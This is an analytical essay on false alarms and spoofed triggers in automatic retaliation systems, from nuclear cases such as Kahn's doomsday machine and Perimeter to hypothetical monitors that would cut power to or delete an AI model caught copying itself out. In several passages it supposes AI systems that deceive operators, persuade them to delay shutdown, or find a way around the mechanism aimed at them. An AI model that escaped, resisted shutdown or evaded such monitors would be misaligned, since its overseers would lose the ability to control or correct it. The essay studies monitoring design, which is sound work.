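# False alarms and spoofed triggers in automatic retaliation systems

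## What makes retaliation automatic, and how it can go wrong

Automatic retaliation is punishment that follows from a trigger condition without a new human decision at the time. Someone decides in advance which act will bring which punishment and sets up a mechanism that detects the act and responds. The best-known examples come from nuclear strategy. In 1960 the American strategist Herman Kahn imagined a machine that would retaliate against an attack without human control, and in the 1980s the Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Perimeter. More recent proposals revive the idea by giving artificial intelligence (AI) a role in launching nuclear weapons. Automatic retaliation is also relevant to how people might deter powerful AI systems from harmful acts.

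Automation is meant to make a threat of retaliation believable by leaving nobody who could decide not to carry it out. This also means that if the trigger fires by mistake, nobody can call off the undeserved punishment.

### Why a punisher might give up the choice

A threat deters only if its target expects the punishment to follow, and that expectation is hard to create when the punishment would also hurt the punisher. Kahn, who worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, discussed this difficulty as the "rationality of irrationality" in *The Arms Race and Its Hazards* (1960). His example, taken from Bertrand Russell, was the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who commits irrevocably to going straight, and convinces the other driver of it, wins. But if the other driver keeps coming anyway, going straight no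 longer makes sense. It can therefore be rational to make a commitment that would be irrational to carry out, and an opponent who sees this may doubt the commitment from the start. An automatic mechanism removes the driver's chance to reconsider.

A punisher may fail to carry out a threat because it has second thoughts, because the target talks it out of retaliating, or because the target disables it before any order goes out. Soviet planners feared the last of these, a sudden strike that would kill the leadership in Moscow. Strategists call such a strike decapitation.

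These worries also apply when humans threaten capable AI systems. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the bargaining model of war to such conflicts. In this model, both sides would do better with a settlement because fighting destroys part of what they are fighting over. They go to war when they disagree about who would win, or when neither can trust the other to keep a bargain. Goldstein considers AI systems with goals that conflict with human goals, roughly human-level power, and the ability to reason strategically, which includes anticipating others' decisions and deceiving them. Such a system might foresee that its operators will be reluctant to switch off something their business depends on, and might persuade them to delay. Goldstein also stresses shifts in power, because AI capabilities grow with data and computing power, sometimes in jumps,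 so terms agreed today may not hold later. Threats have the same problem, since people who can shut a system down this year may no longer be able to next year.

The available punishments for an AI system are shutdown, loss of computing power and deletion. All of them should matter to a system with almost any goal because, as Goldstein notes, more power, autonomy and resources help an AI system promote its goals. Automatic retaliation might cut the electricity to a group of servers as soon as a monitor reported that the model running on them had tried to copy itself elsewhere, before any operator confirmed the report. Threats could also target the people behind the system, as when states threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project.

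Instead of relying on automatic punishment, Goldstein recommends measuring AI capabilities better, capping their growth, making AI systems resemble humans more closely, and giving them a place in democratic institutions. The case for automation therefore rests on the nuclear analogy. This analogy has an important weakness, because a nuclear strike invites the destruction of the country that launches it, whereas operators can usually restart a model that they shut down by mistake. When punishment does little harm to the punisher and can be reversed, humans have less reason to hesitate, so automation does less to make the threat credible. Humans have more reason to hesitate before deleting a model without a backup or shutting down a system that a hospital or a power grid relies on.

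Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, tested whether automation makes threats more credible by surveying over 100 sitting British members of parliament and over 1,000 members of the public. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened a nuclear attack if NATO intervened. Some, chosen at random, read that an automatic system would control the launch, and the rest read that it would remain under ordinary human command. With automation, members of the public were over 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would launch. The parliamentarians were nine points more willing to back down, although on average they did not find the automated threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that automation may have made the politicians less sure of their estimates, and they call the effects modest.

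The survey told its respondents that the automatic system existed, but in practice a state would have to prove it. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, observe that automation is in software, which is hard to show before a crisis. A state that automates its response without being able to show it gives up control without convincing its enemy. Schwartz and Horowitz add that governments are unlikely to publish the source code, since an enemy might find a weakness in it, and that if automated threats work, states have a reason to bluff about having them. An AI system that could read the code of the mechanism aimed at it would be easier to convince than a foreign government, but it would also be well placed to find a way around the mechanism.

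### From event to punishment

Several steps connect an act to its automatic punishment, and each can fail on its own. The table compares a nuclear system with a hypothetical one aimed at an AI model.

| Step | Nuclear system | System aimed at an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A missile leaves its silo | The model copies itself to an outside server |
| Sensor | A satellite registers infrared light | A monitor registers a large outgoing transfer |
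| Classification | Software labels the light a launch | Software labels the transfer an escape |
| Attribution | Analysts or software name the attacking country | Analysts or software name the model, a user or an intruder as the cause |
| Trigger | The finding matches the preset condition | The finding matches the preset condition |
| Punishment | Missiles fly in return | The servers lose power |

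Sensors detect physical traces of an act, and the act itself has to be inferred from them. Horowitz and colleagues point out that in the Soviet false alarm of 1983, the satellites had measured a flash, but the duty officer's screen showed "launch" and "missile strike". If the screen had shown "flash", the officer would have made the inference himself, which would have taken some time.

A false alarm occurs when the trigger condition is met even though no punishable act took place and nobody meant to set it off. The cause is usually a sensor or classification error. With a spoofed trigger, someone deliberately sets off the mechanism by forging evidence or provoking the act, to get another party punished. A missed violation is a punishable act that the trigger fails to register.

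A retaliation system can also respond to a real act by punishing someone who did not commit it. *The Arms Race and Its Hazards* contains an early example, in which Kahn supposed that an American submarine had accidentally fired missiles at the United States. Soviet leaders might know that the missiles were not theirs but doubt that Washington would wait to find out, so they might strike first even though every sensor had worked correctly.

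A more sensitive trigger misses fewer violations but raises more false alarms, and governments differ over which error worries them more. Horowitz and colleagues report that American officials worry mainly about false warnings of attack, while Chinese officials, who doubt that their sensors would detect a disarming strike, worry more about an attack that goes unnoticed. A country that is sure it could retaliate after an attack can tolerate missing the first signs of one. By the same reasoning, an AI developer can tolerate a missed violation only if it expects to be able to shut the model down afterwards.

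Retaliation can be automatic in effect even when a person must approve it, because that person may defer to the machine. Early in the Iraq War of 2003, crews of the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. The crews had the final say over firing, but they trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar. Army investigators blamed automation bias, the tendency to give up one's own judgement to a machine, and described a culture of "trusting the system without question". Such deference makes it harder to judge how automatic a given system is.

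### Kahn's doomsday machine

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Kahn described the extreme case, a device whose only function is to destroy all human life. Air Force Magazine later reprinted the passage as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). Kahn supposed that a country could build the device for about $10 billion, bury it thousands of feet underground, and connect it to a computer that receives signals from hundreds of sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the device would go off. Kahn wrote that, coding errors aside, this would seem to be the ideal deterrent against a direct attack. He used the device to expose the common view that nuclear war leads unstoppably to annihilation, and was not recommending that anyone build it.

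Herman Kahn held that a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, non-accident-prone and controllable, a list reproduced in *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010). The doomsday machine is as frightening and inexorable as a device can be, and Kahn granted that it would minimize the probability of accidents and miscalculations. But it is not controllable. If deterrence fails for any reason, nobody can intervene, and the machine, in his words, "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". Replacing the computer with reliable leaders would not fix the design, since no country would pay to give a few individuals that power over the whole world.

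This argument holds however much the sensors improve. Kahn weighed the damage from a failure separately from its likelihood, and he thought governments given an explicit choice would seriously consider systems that deterred less well but did less harm when they failed. He reported a similar preference when he asked people to choose between an invulnerable force with a one per cent risk of accidental war and a force that was safe from accidents but vulnerable to a clever attack. According to Wohlstetter, most chose the second.

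A variant, the "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine", is closer to what deterring AI systems would require. Its owners would keep the computer well informed about world affairs and publish a detailed criminal code for the Soviet Union. Any violation that the computer detected would end the world. Kahn foresaw that the Soviets would rush to build their own machine and publish their own code, and that the first paragraph of each code would probably forbid the other side's machine. Many people would see building the device as the worst provocation short of an attack. The variant also depends far more on classification. Five nuclear explosions over one country are hard to mistake for anything else, but deciding whether an act breaches a long legal code requires interpretation, as would identifying most of the misconduct that people might want to deter in an AI system.

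Kahn's third device, the "Homicide Pact Machine", would automatically destroy the two opponents, but not everyone else, if deterrence failed. He thought it shared many of the doomsday machine's drawbacks in milder form. He also considered it more dangerous in one respect, because some people no longer found the idea bizarre.

### Perimeter

Some two decades later the Soviet Union developed a system with a family resemblance to the homicide pact. Horowitz and colleagues, who draw on interviews with former Soviet officers, and ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009) give broadly matching accounts of how it worked:

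1. In a crisis, officials switched the system on.
2. Light, radiation, seismic and pressure sensors then monitored Soviet territory for nuclear detonations.
3. If the sensors registered a detonation, the system checked its communication links to the military General Staff. In the absence of an order to halt, it waited for a preset period, somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour.
4. Launch authority then passed to a few duty officers in an underground bunker, past all the normal layers of command.
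5. The officers would launch command rockets, which would fly across the country and transmit launch codes to the surviving missiles in their silos.

The third step contains a dead-man trigger, one that fires when an expected signal stops arriving. This would be dangerous on its own, because a communications breakdown can look the same as the death of the leadership. Also requiring signs of a nuclear explosion screens out most of those cases. The sensors could establish that a warhead had exploded, but neither account includes a step that establishes whose it was, even though the planned retaliation was aimed at the United States. Soviet leaders also feared a Chinese strike, according to Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, a student essay that relies largely on David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand*.

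How much of Perimeter ran without people is disputed. Some former Soviet officials told interviewers that the country had investigated and possibly developed a dead hand, but never put it into operation. Horowitz and colleagues note that these officials may have meant a fully automatic version. Other officials confirmed that the system was active but were vague about how automated it was. Hoffman told ABC News that the Soviets considered and rejected a fully computerised system called Dead Hand. People still use that name for Perimeter, which adds to the confusion. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the strike semi-automatic and notes that only declassification by Russia can show how the system evolved.

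Even if the design of Perimeter were agreed, it would still be uncertain what the bunker crew would do. Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Strategic Rocket Forces who helped build Perimeter, regarded the officers as a "last layer of sanity". In Beudot's account, he believed that they might refuse to launch even during a nuclear attack, because retaliation would be pointless with half the globe already destroyed. Hoffman objected that a well-drilled crew would naturally press the button once the conditions on its short checklist were met. The Patriot shootings give Hoffman's view some support, but the analogy is imperfect because the Patriot crews had little time and believed that they were under attack, while Perimeter's officers would have had a pause in which to consider a far graver act.

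According to the former officers, Perimeter was meant to influence Soviet leaders, which may explain why Moscow kept it secret from Washington even though secrecy seems to defeat the purpose of a deterrent. Under launch on warning, the practice of firing missiles on sensor evidence before any warhead has landed, an ageing general secretary might have had minutes to decide whether an ambiguous signal was real, knowing that his missiles might be gone if he waited. With Perimeter switched on, he could wait, because retaliation would follow without him if the attack was real. If the signal came from a flock of geese, the example Hoffman gave ABC News, he would not have launched by mistake. Bruce Blair, one of the first to write about Perimeter, agreed that by relieving the pressure on leaders it made a launch on false warning less likely and in a sense "made everyone safer". He was also uneasy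 that so few people controlled launch orders, with so much automation around them.

An automatic system can produce fewer undeserved punishments than a hurried human would, depending on what triggers it. Perimeter responded to detonations, which come late and are hard to mistake. This relieved humans of having to decide based on early warning, which comes sooner but is often wrong. The benefit would disappear if the same automation acted on the early warning itself.

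### The proposal for an American dead hand

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) propose an AI-based command system as a response to what they call attack-time compression. A land-based missile gives about 30 minutes of warning and a submarine-launched one about 15, but a hypersonic cruise missile might leave only six. They consider three other remedies, each of which they think has serious drawbacks: forces that could absorb a first strike and still answer it, a policy of striking first on intelligence of an imminent attack, and weapons close enough to an adversary to put it under the same time pressure. Under their proposal, the president would settle in advance which response fits which attack, and the system would detect the attack, select among the approved responses and direct the forces. They stress that it would be "far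 more than an automated 'dead man' switch" because, unlike Perimeter, it would act on its own assessment of the incoming threat without needing to wait for a detonation.

Lowther and McGiffin had reservations about their proposal, writing that AI was not a cure-all, that it had failed many times, and that nuclear conflict offers no repeated games from which a system could learn. They also said they cared more about getting the country to face the loss of decision time than about the particular remedy.

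Within a month, the weapons analyst Luke O'Brien disputed the premise in *Whither Skynet?* (2019), arguing that the new Russian weapons do not shorten the warning time. The Avangard glide vehicle is slower over a long flight path than an ordinary intercontinental missile, and submarine-launched cruise missiles have threatened Washington for decades. O'Brien also doubted that the system would have reliable data. Before a crisis, an adversary has every reason to flood American sensors with false information, and once fighting starts, the sensors and networks are among the first things to fail. It is hard to see how a system that tolerates such gaps would respond any faster than people do. He preferred cheaper ways to protect the chain of command, such as mobile command posts, sealed orders aboard submarines and mid-air refuelling for the president's aircraft.

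Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who has also served in the Pentagon, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that no country has ever attacked another with nuclear missiles, so an early-warning algorithm would have to learn entirely from simulated data. He also said that automation bias might mean a future duty officer does not use his judgement, or that there is no such officer at all. His third point was that a country with a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack, has little need to hurry. In *Strangelove redux*, Field (2019) gives the proposers' answer to this last point, which is that a second strike means a first strike has already landed. That is true, but retaliating faster would not stop the missiles in flight. Speed helps only if it strengthens deterrence beforehand or saves forces that would otherwise be lost.

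*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, which Lowther and McGiffin published about five years after their first article, proposes a more careful design. After taking office, a president would work through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would only speed up the processing of warnings and remind the president of the matching choice. In a crisis, the president could switch it to automatic and tell the adversary so. Several differently designed algorithms would have to agree before any assessment was passed on, and a human would step in where they disagreed. The design would also keep the existing two-sensor rule, which requires radar to confirm what a satellite has detected.

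These safeguards answer part of the criticism. The claim that existing systems collect plenty of data for narrow tasks, such as judging infrared signatures, probably does meet Horowitz's complaint where the task is to recognise a missile launch. Such data does not help with recognising an attack, of which there are still no examples. Agreement among algorithms also protects less than it appears to when they all read the same sensor, because a fault or forgery in that sensor would affect them all. Radar confirmation is the stronger check because it uses a different physical measurement. In automatic mode, the president would have made the judgement at a peacetime meeting, possibly years earlier, about scenarios that might only roughly match the real event.

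Official policy has moved the other way. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in nuclear launches. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, takes this as evidence of a growing international consensus. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) lists meaningful human control first among five principles for the use of AI in nuclear forces. The agreement is informal, however, and Schwartz and Horowitz would like a binding treaty among more of the nuclear powers. They concede that compliance would be extremely hard, perhaps impossible, to verify. The evidence is in software that no government wants to show, and a state trying to prove that its automatic threat is real faces the same obstacle.

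## Why most alarms about rare events are false

An automatic retaliation system responds to an alarm as if the act had happened. For rare acts this is usually a mistake, because most alarms about them are false even when the sensor is very good. A sensor that seldom errs still raises many false alarms when it checks a huge number of innocent cases, and these outnumber the few real violations.

### Bayes' rule for alarms

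Three quantities determine how much trust an alarm deserves. The base rate, b, is the share of checked cases that involve a violation. The detection rate, d, is the share of violations that set off the alarm, and the false-positive rate, f, is the share of innocent cases that do.

Violations make up a fraction b of all cases, and a fraction d of them raise the alarm, so real alarms occur in db of all cases. Innocent cases make up the remaining 1 − b, and a fraction f of them raise the alarm, so false alarms occur in f(1 − b) of all cases. Dividing the real alarms by all the alarms gives Bayes' rule:

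share of alarms that are real = db / (db + f(1 − b))

Suppose that a monitor checks every outgoing data transfer from AI models for attempts by a model to copy itself to an outside server. Suppose also that one transfer in a million is such an attempt, and that the monitor catches 99 per cent of attempts and wrongly flags one innocent transfer in 1,000. These figures are illustrative. In a billion transfers, the monitor would flag 990 of the 1,000 attempts and about a million innocent transfers. Only about one alarm in a thousand would be real, so a system that cut the power at every alarm would punish innocent models about a thousand times for each attempt it caught.

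The same rule is easier to use with odds. Before the alarm, the odds of a violation are b to 1 − b, here about one to a million. The alarm multiplies them by d/f, here 990. That is strong evidence by most standards, but it raises the odds only to about one to a thousand. For half of all alarms to be real, f would have to be about as small as b. Raising the detection rate from 99 to 100 per cent would make almost no difference.

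In 2000, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* applied Bayes' rule to software that detects computer break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is. Axelsson imagined a small network that each day writes a million log records and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records, so the base rate is 20 in a million. With a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 (the share of harmless records wrongly flagged), about 66 per cent of alarms would be real if the software caught every intrusion, and 58 per cent if it caught 70 per cent of them. With a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, only about 2 per cent of alarms would be real, even if the software caught every intrusion.

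When Axelsson compared this requirement with published tests, several detectors produced false alarms at ten to a thousand times the rate he could accept. The best detectors came close to his target, but he doubted how well those results would carry over to real networks. He also conceded that his base rates were subjective. Two decades later, Erbacher and colleagues revisited his argument in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) and urged researchers to study false positives as closely as successful detections.

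Axelsson worried mainly that security officers would soon learn to ignore the alarms. Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested to him that most people stop trusting a device well before half of its alarms are false. This distrust is dangerous during a real intrusion, but it also protects innocent people, because an officer who has seen a hundred false alarms will check the next one before acting. An automatic system lacks this protection because it responds the same way no matter how many false alarms came before.

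### Two sensors and the faults they share

An obvious remedy is to require a second sensor to agree, as the two-sensor rule does for missile warnings. Suppose a second, equally accurate monitor watches for the copying attempts by a different method, and the system fires only when both raise the alarm. If their errors are independent, both will flag an innocent transfer only once in a million times (0.001 × 0.001), and both will still catch 98 per cent of real attempts. About half of the joint alarms are then real, compared with one in a thousand for a single monitor.

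Both monitors may also share a fault, such as a corrupted log that both read or a software update that affects both. If such a fault makes them err together once in 10,000 cases, it is ten times rarer than the errors of either monitor alone, but it raises joint false alarms from one per million innocent transfers to about 101. The share of alarms that are real then falls to about 1 per cent.

Improving the monitors does not fix this. The share of joint alarms that are real would still be about 1 per cent if each monitor wrongly flagged only one innocent transfer in 100,000, or if a third monitor of the original quality were added, as long as the shared fault affected them all. If a fault affects all the sensors with probability c, their agreement can multiply the odds of a violation by at most 1/c, which here is 10,000. Even with otherwise perfect sensors, half of the joint alarms would be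 real only if the shared fault were as rare as the violations. A designer with two good sensors therefore gains more from finding the faults they share than from improving either one.

Sensors can also fail together even when nothing connects them. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program to avoid repeating each other's errors. The combined versions were more reliable than a single one, but much less reliable than they would have been if they had failed independently. One reason is that teams make similar mistakes. Another is that some inputs are harder than others. When one version fails, the input is more likely to be a hard one, so the other versions are also more likely to fail on it.

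The worked example shows how strong this second effect can be. Suppose 1 per cent of innocent transfers look suspicious, perhaps because they are large, encrypted and sent at night. Each monitor wrongly flags one in ten of these and none of the rest, so its overall false-positive rate is still one in 1,000. But both monitors wrongly flag the same transfer in 1 per cent × 10 per cent × 10 per cent of cases, or one in 10,000. This is as bad as the corrupted log, although neither monitor is faulty or affects the other.

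Physically different sensors help because conditions that cause an error in one may not affect the other. For example, sunlight can dazzle an infrared satellite without disturbing a radar. This protection depends on keeping the readings separate all the way to the trigger, since software that combines them can introduce a new fault that affects both.

### Fewer false alarms, more misses

Operators can also reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before the alarm goes off, but with a given sensor this always means missing more violations. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a report by the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, illustrates this tradeoff with a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees, ten of whom are spies. The Council assumed a lie-detector test more accurate than it thought real polygraphs could be.

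| Setting of the test | Spies caught | Spies missed | Loyal employees who fail | Share of failures who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Strict | 2 | 8 | 39 | 5% |

The strict setting falsely accuses over 1,500 fewer loyal employees, but it misses eight of the ten spies, and about 19 in every 20 accusations are still false. Among 10,000 criminal suspects of whom half are guilty, by contrast, between 83 and 98 per cent of those who fail the test are guilty, depending on the setting. The National Research Council found that the base rate affected the number of innocent people accused for each guilty one much more than either the test's accuracy or its setting did. An automatic trigger that works well on people already suspected on other evidence may therefore work very badly when its owner applies it to everyone.

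### When an alarm justifies firing

A low share of real alarms does not by itself make it wrong to act. People leave a building when the fire alarm sounds, although most such alarms are false, because leaving costs little and burning to death costs a great deal. The same comparison gives a rule for automatic punishment. Let p be the probability that the alarm is real, W the cost of a wrong punishment and M the cost of a missed violation. Firing has an expected cost of (1 − p)W, and holding fire has an expected cost of pM. Firing is better only if

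p / (1 − p) > W / M

The left side is the odds that the alarm is real. With the single monitor, these are about one to 1,000, so firing makes sense only if a missed violation is at least about 1,000 times as bad as a wrong punishment. With two independent monitors, a missed violation need only be about as bad as a wrong punishment. With the shared fault, it must be about 100 times as bad.

When the response is retaliation, M should include only the harm that firing would prevent, such as further attacks or a loss of deterrence. Retaliation cannot undo harm the violation has already done, so counting that harm in M makes firing look better than it is.

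The rule can justify acting on a very low probability when acting does little harm, as an American intelligence failure shows. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2016) models the choice facing a United States Navy analyst in the ten days before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, on the Hawaiian island of Oahu, on 7 December 1941. The analyst does not know where the Japanese aircraft carriers are going or how urgent their orders are. The starting probabilities, based on documents of the time, are about 86 per cent that the target is Manila Bay in the Philippines and just under 10 per cent that it is Oahu. The model then moves the fleet across a map of the Pacific in twelve-hour steps and revises the probabilities with Bayes' rule after each step.

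The only new evidence is radio silence. Naval intelligence took the silence to mean that the carriers were in home waters. In the model, a fleet crossing the open ocean is just as likely to be silent, so an attack on Oahu becomes slightly more probable with each quiet day. Even on 6 December, the modelled chance of such an attack within a week is only 2.5 per cent. Warning Oahu is nevertheless the better choice in the model on 2 December, because Blum and Paté-Cornell treat an attack without warning as 100,000 times as bad as an alert. By the rule above, odds of one to 100,000 would be enough to justify a warning.

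They found no record of how American commanders weighed these harms, and they say their figures rest only on their own "sense of history". The result depends strongly on those figures. The model also assumes that war is certain to come, so an alert can be premature but never false. Its reasoning supports sending ships to sea on a faint suspicion, because the ships can return, but it doesn't support bombing Japan on the same suspicion, because a mistake would kill thousands of people and start a war that might not otherwise have happened.

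This difference is greatest when nobody can undo the punishment. Suppose, with invented figures, that an escaped AI model would do 5,000 units of harm that a prompt response could prevent, and that a wrongful one-hour shutdown does one unit. A shutdown is then justified if the odds of a violation are at least one to 5,000, and a single monitor's alarm is enough to meet that threshold. Now suppose that the response is to delete the model without a backup, which does 10,000 units of harm if the alarm is false. The odds must then be at least two to one in favour of a violation, and even a joint alarm from two independent monitors only raises them to about one to one. Kahn's doomsday machine is the extreme case, because wrongly killing everyone does at least as much harm as any violation could.

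Waiting is also more valuable when the punishment is permanent, because a mistaken shutdown can be reversed if later evidence exposes the error, while a deletion cannot. Anyone who can safely wait should therefore collect more evidence before doing anything permanent. The National Research Council reached a similar conclusion about polygraphs, advising agencies that use them for screening to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further, not as grounds for dismissal or discipline. In computer security, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies because acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring all of them makes the detector useless. Waiting is hardest under launch on warning, because the missiles needed for the response may be destroyed within minutes.

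### What a quiet record proves

Years without a false alarm are weaker evidence of an automatic system's reliability than they sound. If the false-positive rate is f and the checks are independent, the chance of n innocent checks without a false alarm is (1 − f) to the power n. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for f gives roughly 3/n, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this formula to surgeons who had not yet had a disaster with a new operation, provided that they had treated more than 30 patients.

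A system that makes one check a day and raises no alarms for ten years has passed 3,650 checks. Its false-positive rate could still be as high as one in 1,200, not much better than the single monitor in the example. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take three million checks without an alarm, or more than 8,000 years at that pace. A system that checks a million transfers a year reaches three million in three years, but this only works if the checks are independent. If one faulty update would corrupt every check that afternoon, those thousands of checks count as little more than one trial of the update.

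Littlewood and Strigini reach a similarly discouraging result by a different argument. If all we know about a system is that it has run for a certain time without failure, we should expect a 50:50 chance that it will fail within another period of the same length. Testing can support a much stronger claim only if there were good reasons to believe it before the test began. When they returned to the problem in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulation and the software that marks its results are correct, and longer simulation does not remove that doubt.

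A quiet record covers only the conditions in which the system ran, so years of peacetime operation may be a poor guide to a crisis, when forces move and sensors receive unusual signals. And if no violation has occurred, the record contains no evidence about the detection rate, because a disconnected alarm would also have stayed quiet.

The opposite mistake is to treat the upper limit as the best estimate. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) describe the case of Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The disorder she tested positive for affects about one baby in 250,000. If the false-positive rate were truly zero, as observed, she would certainly have been ill. If it were at the 3/n limit, the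 probability would be under 2 per cent. When they also drew on what medical experts knew about the test, they estimated 5.3 per cent.

They point out that the apparently cautious 3/n limit made the danger to the child look smaller. A high estimate of the false-positive rate reduces the risk of acting on a false alarm but increases the risk of dismissing a real one. For an automatic system, it is better to use the most realistic estimate and let W and M account for the difference between the two errors.

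### Unknown base rates

All of these calculations need a base rate, which nobody has for a new kind of event. Nobody knows how often an advanced AI model will try to escape, and no country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack. We can still apply Bayes' rule by trying a range of possible base rates. The table shows the share of alarms that would be real for the monitors in the example, at base rates that differ by a factor of 100,000.

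| Base rate | One monitor | Two independent monitors | Two monitors with a shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99.99% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 99.9% | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 99% | 49% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 91% | 9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 49% | 1% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01% | 9% | 0.1% |

The objection is right that the probability that an alarm is real depends heavily on the base rate. With one monitor, it ranges from near certainty to one in 10,000. But deciding whether to fire requires only judging whether the base rate is high enough to make firing worthwhile. If punishing wrongly and missing a violation are equally bad, that threshold is about one in 1,000 for a single monitor, one in 10,000 for the pair with the shared fault, and one in a million for the independent pair. On that assumption, anyone who proposes automatic punishment based on a single monitor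 is claiming that at least one case in 1,000 is a violation, and has to defend that claim.

Rough limits on a base rate are often available. The National Research Council could not know how many spies worked in American security agencies, but it reasoned that the proportion was almost certainly far below 1 per cent, even if there were ten times as many serious cases as the press had reported. The 3/n formula can also be used to set a limit. About 24,000 days have passed since 1960 without a nuclear missile attack, so the upper limit is about one in 8,000 per day. If a warning system checked once a day and was as accurate as the single monitor, at most about 11 per cent of its alarms would be real. This fits the record of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missiles, whose attack warnings have all been false. However, the calculation assumes that an attack is equally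 likely every day, when it is much more likely on some days than on others.

A wrong starting probability can do serious damage in a crisis. If Blum and Paté-Cornell had started by treating all possible targets as equally likely, the estimated chance of an attack on Manila Bay by 11 December would have been 16 per cent instead of 71. They stress that their method processes new evidence consistently but cannot reveal that the initial probabilities were wrong. A human analyst may notice that the world no longer fits the assumptions, but an automatic trigger keeps using the base rate its designers chose.

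The threat itself can also lower the base rate of violations. If it deters some of them, innocent cases still produce false alarms at the old rate, so a larger share of punishments is undeserved. An owner who set the trigger using the number of violations before the threat existed would then be too quick to retaliate.

Unlike the share of alarms that are false, the number of false alarms hardly depends on the base rate. When violations are rare, it is the false-positive rate multiplied by the number of checks. At a million checks a year, one monitor would punish an innocent model about 1,000 times, two monitors with the shared fault about 100 times, and two independent monitors about once, whether there were ten real violations or none.

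## How wrongful punishment weakens deterrence

An agent has less reason to behave if it risks being punished anyway. False alarms therefore weaken the threat of retaliation as well as harming the innocent. An outsider who wants the threat to fail can cause more false alarms on purpose.

### The compliance condition

Suppose an agent would gain g by breaking a rule, and the penalty would cost it D. As before, d is the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. An agent that violates can expect g − dD, and one that complies can expect to lose fD. It therefore complies only if

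g ≤ (d − f)D

Suppose the system punishes a violator with probability d = 0.9 and a complier with probability f = 0.05, and the penalty is D = 100. The expected penalty is then 90 for violating and 5 for complying, so the threat deters violations that would gain the violator up to 85. Without false alarms, it would deter violations that gain up to 90.

Raising the chance of punishing the innocent by one percentage point weakens deterrence as much as lowering the chance of punishing the guilty by one point. The economist Ivan Png derived this result for courts in 1986, and *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence* (Garoupa and Rizzolli, 2012) illustrates it with a $50 fine. If courts convict half of all offenders and no innocent people, the fine deters anyone who would gain less than $25 from the crime. If they also convict one innocent person in ten, it deters only those who would gain less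 than $20.

However, only false alarms lead to innocent agents being punished. Suppose a more sensitive trigger raises the detection rate d from 0.90 to 0.96 and the false-alarm rate f from 0.05 to 0.10. The largest temptation it deters rises from 85 to 86, so an owner who cares only about deterrence would choose it, even though it punishes twice as many innocent agents.

Png's result assumes that the agent simply adds up expected gains and losses. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, show that wrongful punishment weakens deterrence more than failing to punish the guilty does if people dislike risk, feel losses more keenly than gains, or particularly resent being punished when innocent. Lando (2004), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, points to an opposing effect, in which measurement errors can make people comply more than the law requires.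 For example, a driver who distrusts the speed camera may drive well below the limit. An AI model might likewise avoid any data transfer that could look suspicious, which would make it somewhat less useful. But caution helps only against alarms that the agent's own conduct can prevent, and someone can forge an alarm however carefully the agent behaves.

### What a spoofer does to the condition

Suppose an outsider sets off the trigger with probability s, whatever the agent does. The agent now escapes punishment only if both the outsider and the sensor leave the trigger alone. Its risk of punishment is 1 − (1 − d)(1 − s) if it violates and 1 − (1 − f)(1 − s) if it complies. Subtracting the second from the first gives a new condition:

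g ≤ (1 − s)(d − f)D

If s = 0.5, the agent faces a 95 per cent risk if it violates and a 52.5 per cent risk if it complies. The largest temptation the threat deters falls by half, from 85 to 42.5, because half the time the agent will suffer the penalty whatever it does.

This calculation assumes that a second punishment adds nothing to the first. Lando's main argument concerns punishments that do add up. A driver who might receive a ticket for somebody else's speeding still pays an extra fine for her own, so the risk of the wrong ticket does not change her incentive to slow down. The factor (1 − s) therefore applies to punishments that can happen only once, such as deleting a model or destroying a country, but not to fines or to one-hour shutdowns that the owner imposes separately for each alarm.

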